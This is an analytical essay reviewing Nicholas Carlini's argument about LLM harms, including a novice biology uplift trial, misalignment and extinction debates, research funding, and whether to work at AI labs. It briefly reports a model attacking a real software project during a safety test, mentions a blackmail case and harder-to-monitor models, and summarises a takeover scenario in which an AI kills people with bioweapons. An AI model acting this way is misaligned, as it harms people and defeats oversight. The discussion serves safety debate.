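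*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the idea in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

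The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

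The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of virologists, but it can't settle the question for later models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. That doubt is a problem for anyone who relies on Carlini's if-then statements.

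### Misalignment

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but misalignment does not. A misaligned model consistently acts towards ends that its makers and users didn't intend. Carlini sometimes says that such a model "wants" something, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. Stockfish makes moves that bring it closer to winning whatever position it is in, though it doesn't literally want anything. A model might work towards some harmful end in the same way. This consistency separates misalignment from an accident such as the deleted database.

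Real cases can be harder to classify. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In replays, it attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. This wasn't misuse, because nobody meant to harm the project, and the replays make it hard to call the attack an accident. But the model may have been using unacceptable means to complete its assigned task rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

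People who worry most about misalignment expect it to kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, and say they mean this literally. *AI 2027*, a scenario by other writers, describes one way it could happen. An AI covers the land around people with factories and solar panels until the people are in its way, then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

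Carlini disagrees with most of the book and thinks its scenario is coherent but quite unlikely. He says there are reasonable arguments against the book but doesn't set them out in the November essay. In March he had given part of an answer, arguing that an AI could kill everyone only if it were highly capable and could act without human review, since people would reject any plan that killed them. He expected models to do other serious harm before they reached that point, so he considered extinction "strictly less likely" than the other harms.

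This argument puts only an upper limit on the danger. If extinction can't happen without large automated attacks happening first, it can't be more likely than those attacks. Once the attacks have happened, the limit is 100% and no longer helps estimate how likely extinction is. Carlini also concedes that the argument fails if a model improves itself from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, because people would have no time to react to the earlier harms. He doesn't think such rapid improvement is likely.

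Carlini objects to dismissing the idea because it sounds like science fiction. Today's models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years ago. In the November essay, he also mentions an old article that declared nuclear weapons impossible, which he says was published a couple of years before somebody built one. The article shows that a confident dismissal can be wrong, though many other things that people called impossible have never happened. So anyone who thinks that models won't cause such a catastrophe should have scientific reasons. Carlini admits that he doesn't know how to do effective research on misalignment, and asks people who do to try.

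## Why work on every risk, and whether the models are worth it

After listing the harms, Carlini argues that researchers should work on all of them. Earlier in the essay, he draws an analogy to protests at a coal-fired power plant. The plant's neighbours protest because they live with the ash and soot. Other people, who mostly live further away, protest because burning coal will change the climate over decades. A third group opposes the protesters, with signs saying that pollution is good for you. Carlini thinks the neighbours and the climate protesters are close allies, and that people who worry about present harms from language models should likewise see those who worry about extinction as allies. Their common opponents are the people who push ahead without caring about safety.

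The comparison works because burning less coal helps with both problems. But a plant can also fit filters that catch the soot and let the carbon dioxide through. So how much the two sides can work together depends on whether they want the same remedies.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini had explained why he thinks the quarrel does damage. He divides opinion about AI into four camps: enthusiasts, sceptics who think the technology is a grift, researchers who study present harms such as biased parole decisions, and people who expect AI to kill everyone. Public debate tends to narrow to whether AI will kill everyone. Only the last camp says it will, and the public ignores that camp because the idea sounds insane. Carlini would rather have everyone except the enthusiasts agree that things could go very badly if models become highly capable. He thinks sceptics can accept this without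 changing their view of the technology, just as he would happily promise to sue the officials behind the round-earth conspiracy if someone proved that the earth was flat.

### Why the risks need not compete

Carlini wants people who now make models more capable to work on safety instead. He isn't asking anyone to move between near-term and long-term safety work. He accepts that work on one risk would take time from the others if the number of safety researchers were fixed, but he denies that it is.

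Many researchers who now work on improving language models could work on safety instead. Carlini looked briefly through the papers at COLM 2025 and found that about 80% were about making language models better. About 20% were related to safety on a very generous count, and about 10% on a stricter one. The split in 2024 was about the same. This is a rough count at one conference, but it supports his point. If a tenth of the papers on better models had been about safety instead, the stricter figure would have risen from 10% to 18% without any safety researcher having to change subject.

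Carlini also argues that researchers aren't interchangeable. Someone who is good at studying unfair hiring software may be no good at studying misalignment, so making them switch to it could lose useful work and gain little.

His last reason would apply even if the number of researchers were fixed. He thinks that, for now, progress on any one harm helps with the others, because "we are so far away from doing reasonable and sensible things". He gives no examples, but his list of harms suggests some. A model that reliably refused to help criminals would be less useful for both phishing and making a virus.

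Carlini does give an exception. Some people who fear extinction want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. He calls this entirely reasonable if you believe that everyone is going to die, but extremely heavy-handed otherwise. A mild conflict of this kind already exists, though Carlini treats such conflicts as a matter for the future. Anthropic and OpenAI use filters against biological weapons that inspect almost everyone's conversations, and mass surveillance is also on his list of risks, although most users would probably accept these filters.

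In March 2025 Carlini had made a stronger claim, that working on near-term risks first was one of the best ways to prevent extinction. Rules and institutions built for the smaller harms could later cover the larger ones. He admitted that a sudden jump to superhuman models would leave no time for this. The plan could also fail if progress is slow, because people might get used to the smaller harms while courts argued over who was liable for cyberattacks and the models kept improving. The November position is safer in both cases, since some people would be working to prevent extinction from the start.

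### Three objections

In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that research on current harms and AI safety research "start from different premises", the first from civil and human rights and the second from "fake scenarios". If the scenarios are fake, work on them prevents nothing, and Carlini is wrong that progress on one side helps the other. Carlini replies only that he doesn't find the framing helpful, which is a weak answer, but his essay contains a better one. People with different premises can want the same thing, as the coal protesters do, and whether a scenario is fake depends on how capable models become, which Carlini says he can't predict. He also agrees with Bender and Hanna that nobody needs a thought experiment about a rogue AI to recognise conditions that no human should have to endure.

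Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI Snake Oil* against letting existential risk "detract" from more immediate harms. Their objection is partly about attention, and Carlini's point that researchers aren't interchangeable doesn't address that part. A legislature has limited time for AI, no matter who does the research. Carlini reports that Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the sentence and wishes he hadn't used the word "detract". Even if this second-hand report is accurate, Kapoor may not have changed his mind about what matters most.

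The researchers from Brown University's CNTR were responding to the talk, but their objection applies equally to the essay. They call the appeal for collaboration a nice sentiment that falsely assumes both sides have equal funding and support. They argue that billionaires who gain from the growth of language models pay for much of the work on extinction risk, while the Trump administration's cuts have fallen hardest on the universities and civil-society groups that study harm to people now. CNTR welcomes one move in the other direction, a $500 million, five-year programme called Humanity AI that ten philanthropic leaders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, launched in October 2025.

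This objection is the hardest for Carlini to meet, because money can be moved between causes even if researchers can't. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on misalignment can't give the same million to a group that helps rejected tenants. Recruiting from the other 80% doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher who stops making models better still needs a salary, and AI companies are among the employers best able to pay one. Carlini doesn't discuss funding in the essay. He could consistently ask donors to give more to near-term work, since nothing he says commits him to the present division of funds.

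CNTR also dislikes the idea of researchers choosing problems by what scares them: "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them." It wants researchers to serve the communities that AI already harms. Carlini's advice to pick a problem that suits one's skills gives those communities no say.

### "You made the problem"

None of this gives a researcher who improves models a reason to stop, so Carlini appeals to responsibility. Unlike the cryptographer at CRYPTO, the COLM audience had helped create the problem, so he told them it was their job to fix it.

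The principle is familiar from ordinary life, but it applies more strongly to some of the audience than to others. A student with one paper on a faster training method has contributed much less to the harms than a company that trains and sells a model. The principle is also in tension with the claim that researchers aren't interchangeable. If nobody can assign Carlini an arbitrary problem and expect good work, nobody can expect it from someone who has spent ten years on faster training either.

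Carlini asks people to make a change they are suited to make. He has moved half of his own time to more speculative risks, but he still spends that half on computer security, so he moved less far from his training than many of his listeners would. He won't write papers on unemployment because he doesn't know how to think about economics, but he hopes that an economist who has moved into machine learning will.

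He also says he doesn't want to look like someone who spent the 1950s improving cigarettes, work that could be very good science and still be bad for people. This comparison implies a stricter standard than the one he sets for his audience. Most people would want a tobacco chemist to stop improving cigarettes, not just spend half the week on lung disease. Whether people should likewise stop improving language models depends on whether the models do more harm than good.

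### Compared with what, and for whom

Near the end of the essay, Carlini says readers will have guessed that he has no answer to whether the models are worth it. "I don't know," he writes. He works on them because he thinks there is a really good chance that they will be extremely valuable and change society for the better. But he also thinks that the people who build them have a responsibility to find a better answer than his.

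Whether language models are "worth it" depends on the alternative. If the alternative is that nobody ever builds them, then all their harms and all their benefits count. If it is to build them five years later with better safeguards, the main loss is five years of benefits, and the harm avoided could be large. If one careful company drops out while its rivals carry on, most of the harms happen anyway. Carlini asks at the outset whether "we" should be creating these models, which suggests a collective choice, but most of his advice is for individuals, who can't make that choice.

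The gains and losses also fall on different people. Carlini mentions "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to the newspaper *The Press* that urged people to destroy every machine. He thinks its author had real grounds for concern but couldn't see how much better machines would make life 150 years later. He cut this from the talk and asks readers not to make too much of it, since language models may turn out differently. But a worker who lost a trade in 1863 never saw the hospitals and aeroplanes that came later, and Adam Raine's parents will not get their son back even if a later model cures cancer. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can't settle whether it is acceptable to impose such losses on people who never agreed to them, and Carlini doesn't take up that question.

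### Extreme benefits and extreme risks

Carlini asks readers who find the long-term risks fanciful to look at the benefits they expect from AI and then think again about the risks. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, for example, lists among the possible benefits the treatment of nearly all infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. *Quoting Nicholas Carlini*, a blog post on hpc.social, a site for people who work with supercomputers, argues more directly that many of the promised benefits sound just as fanciful as the risks, and that people should be equally realistic about both.

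This is a good argument against anyone who expects AI to produce cures but dismisses the catastrophes as science fiction. A model that could double the human lifespan would presumably know enough biology to help someone make a dangerous virus. But the outcomes needn't be equally likely just because they require similar capabilities. For misalignment to kill everyone, a model would have to be that capable and also act against its makers' intentions without anyone stopping it. Someone who expects neither extreme is also consistent, and only has to weigh present harms against present benefits such as faster programming.

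In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) sets out to map the risks of AI, and describes his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with them. Anyone who uses the earlier essay to justify building the models should therefore multiply the benefits it describes by the chance of reaching them safely.

Carlini attempts no such calculation. He spends only a few paragraphs on benefits, takes the large ones from Amodei, and puts no number on any of them. In March he had said that people don't have to "prepare" for benefits in the way they do for risks. This is a fair reason to give a talk about risks, but deciding whether the models are worth it requires weighing the benefits against them.

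The missing numbers could change the answer. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths, and very few benefits could outweigh that. A one in 10,000 chance amounts to 800,000 deaths, which a cure for one common disease might make up for in a year or two. Carlini calls the scenario in *AI 2027* quite unlikely, which could describe either probability.

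### Whether to take part

People can doubt that anyone should build language models and still work for a company that builds them. Carlini says he wouldn't work at Anthropic if he thought the models were "definitely net negative". That is a weak test, since someone who was 80% sure that they did more harm than good could pass it. He also says he believes he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits. This test is stricter, but it is unclear what it requires of someone who is unsure which is greater. Neither test accounts for the effect of his own work, and a safety researcher might do good even at a harmful company.

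Two other Anthropic employees have given fuller reasons, one for joining and one for leaving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published sixteen days before Carlini's essay, Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He had spent nearly seven years at the foundation studying the risks of AI, and he is far more pessimistic than Carlini. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk, and the only justification he finds viable is that someone else will build the technology anyway.

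This reasoning can become circular, because each company gives the others an excuse. Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic should behave as it wishes all its rivals would. He answers that some rivals would carry on regardless, so a policy of restraint wouldn't bind them. But he supports a global agreement to hold back until people understand how to build superintelligence safely, and he thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone.

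Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for example by publishing safety research and supporting regulation, but he isn't sure. He doesn't think the answer decides whether he should work there. He cares more about whether his own work would do good, and he says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after about three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He said people at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they don't trust any rival to be as careful. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure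 to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor.

Coxon and Carlsmith largely agree about the danger, but disagree about whether the existence of worse competitors justifies taking part. Coxon worked on how to train models, while Carlsmith went to work on how they should behave, so by Carlsmith's own test, one of them could be right to leave and the other right to stay. Carlini works on Anthropic's safeguards, which is closer to Carlsmith's job.

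Coxon's colleagues did not dispute how serious the risk was. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Such tools would change the conditions of the race, which one person's resignation can't do.

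### The money

Carlini says that he would gain financially if language models succeed, and that people should take this into account when reading his opinion. The sums can be large, since Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Carlini doesn't say how much stock he has, if any.

Carlini's interest in his employer's success matters less for his list of harms, since most of them would put readers off its product. A company can benefit from a reputation for candour, but readers can check the evidence for each harm themselves. He gives no argument for his belief that there is a "really good chance" of great benefits, so readers can't check that in the same way. Because this belief is also his reason for staying at the company, it deserves less weight than any other part of the essay.

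Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI, Axios reports. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now. A reader had objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but gave weight to what he could donate and to his own security and freedom. Another Anthropic employee replied that friends, status and a stable job put more pressure on a person's judgement than shares do. If so, disclosing a financial interest reveals only some of the pressure on that person's judgement.

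### Carlini's later statements

The essay's main question seems to have attracted little public discussion. Willison, who had mentioned Carlini in a dozen posts by June 2026, quoted the passage on blackmail without comment. The hpc.social post discusses only the consistency argument, and the accounts from Brown and UMass are about the talk.

Carlini came closer to an answer in February 2026, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. He hadn't expected this to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026, and it left him excited and uneasy. He used to look for security flaws in companies' products, and he worried that programmers would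 now release software they had never checked themselves.

He then wrote that he expects "the positive applications to outweigh the negative". This is more definite than "I don't know", but the sentence before it is about the enormous amount of new code models will make possible, so he may have meant only automated programming. He was also writing on his employer's website, and again didn't estimate the benefits or the harms. His interview with Risky Business that April was about finding and exploiting software flaws. He doesn't appear to have returned in public to the question of whether language models as a whole are worth it.
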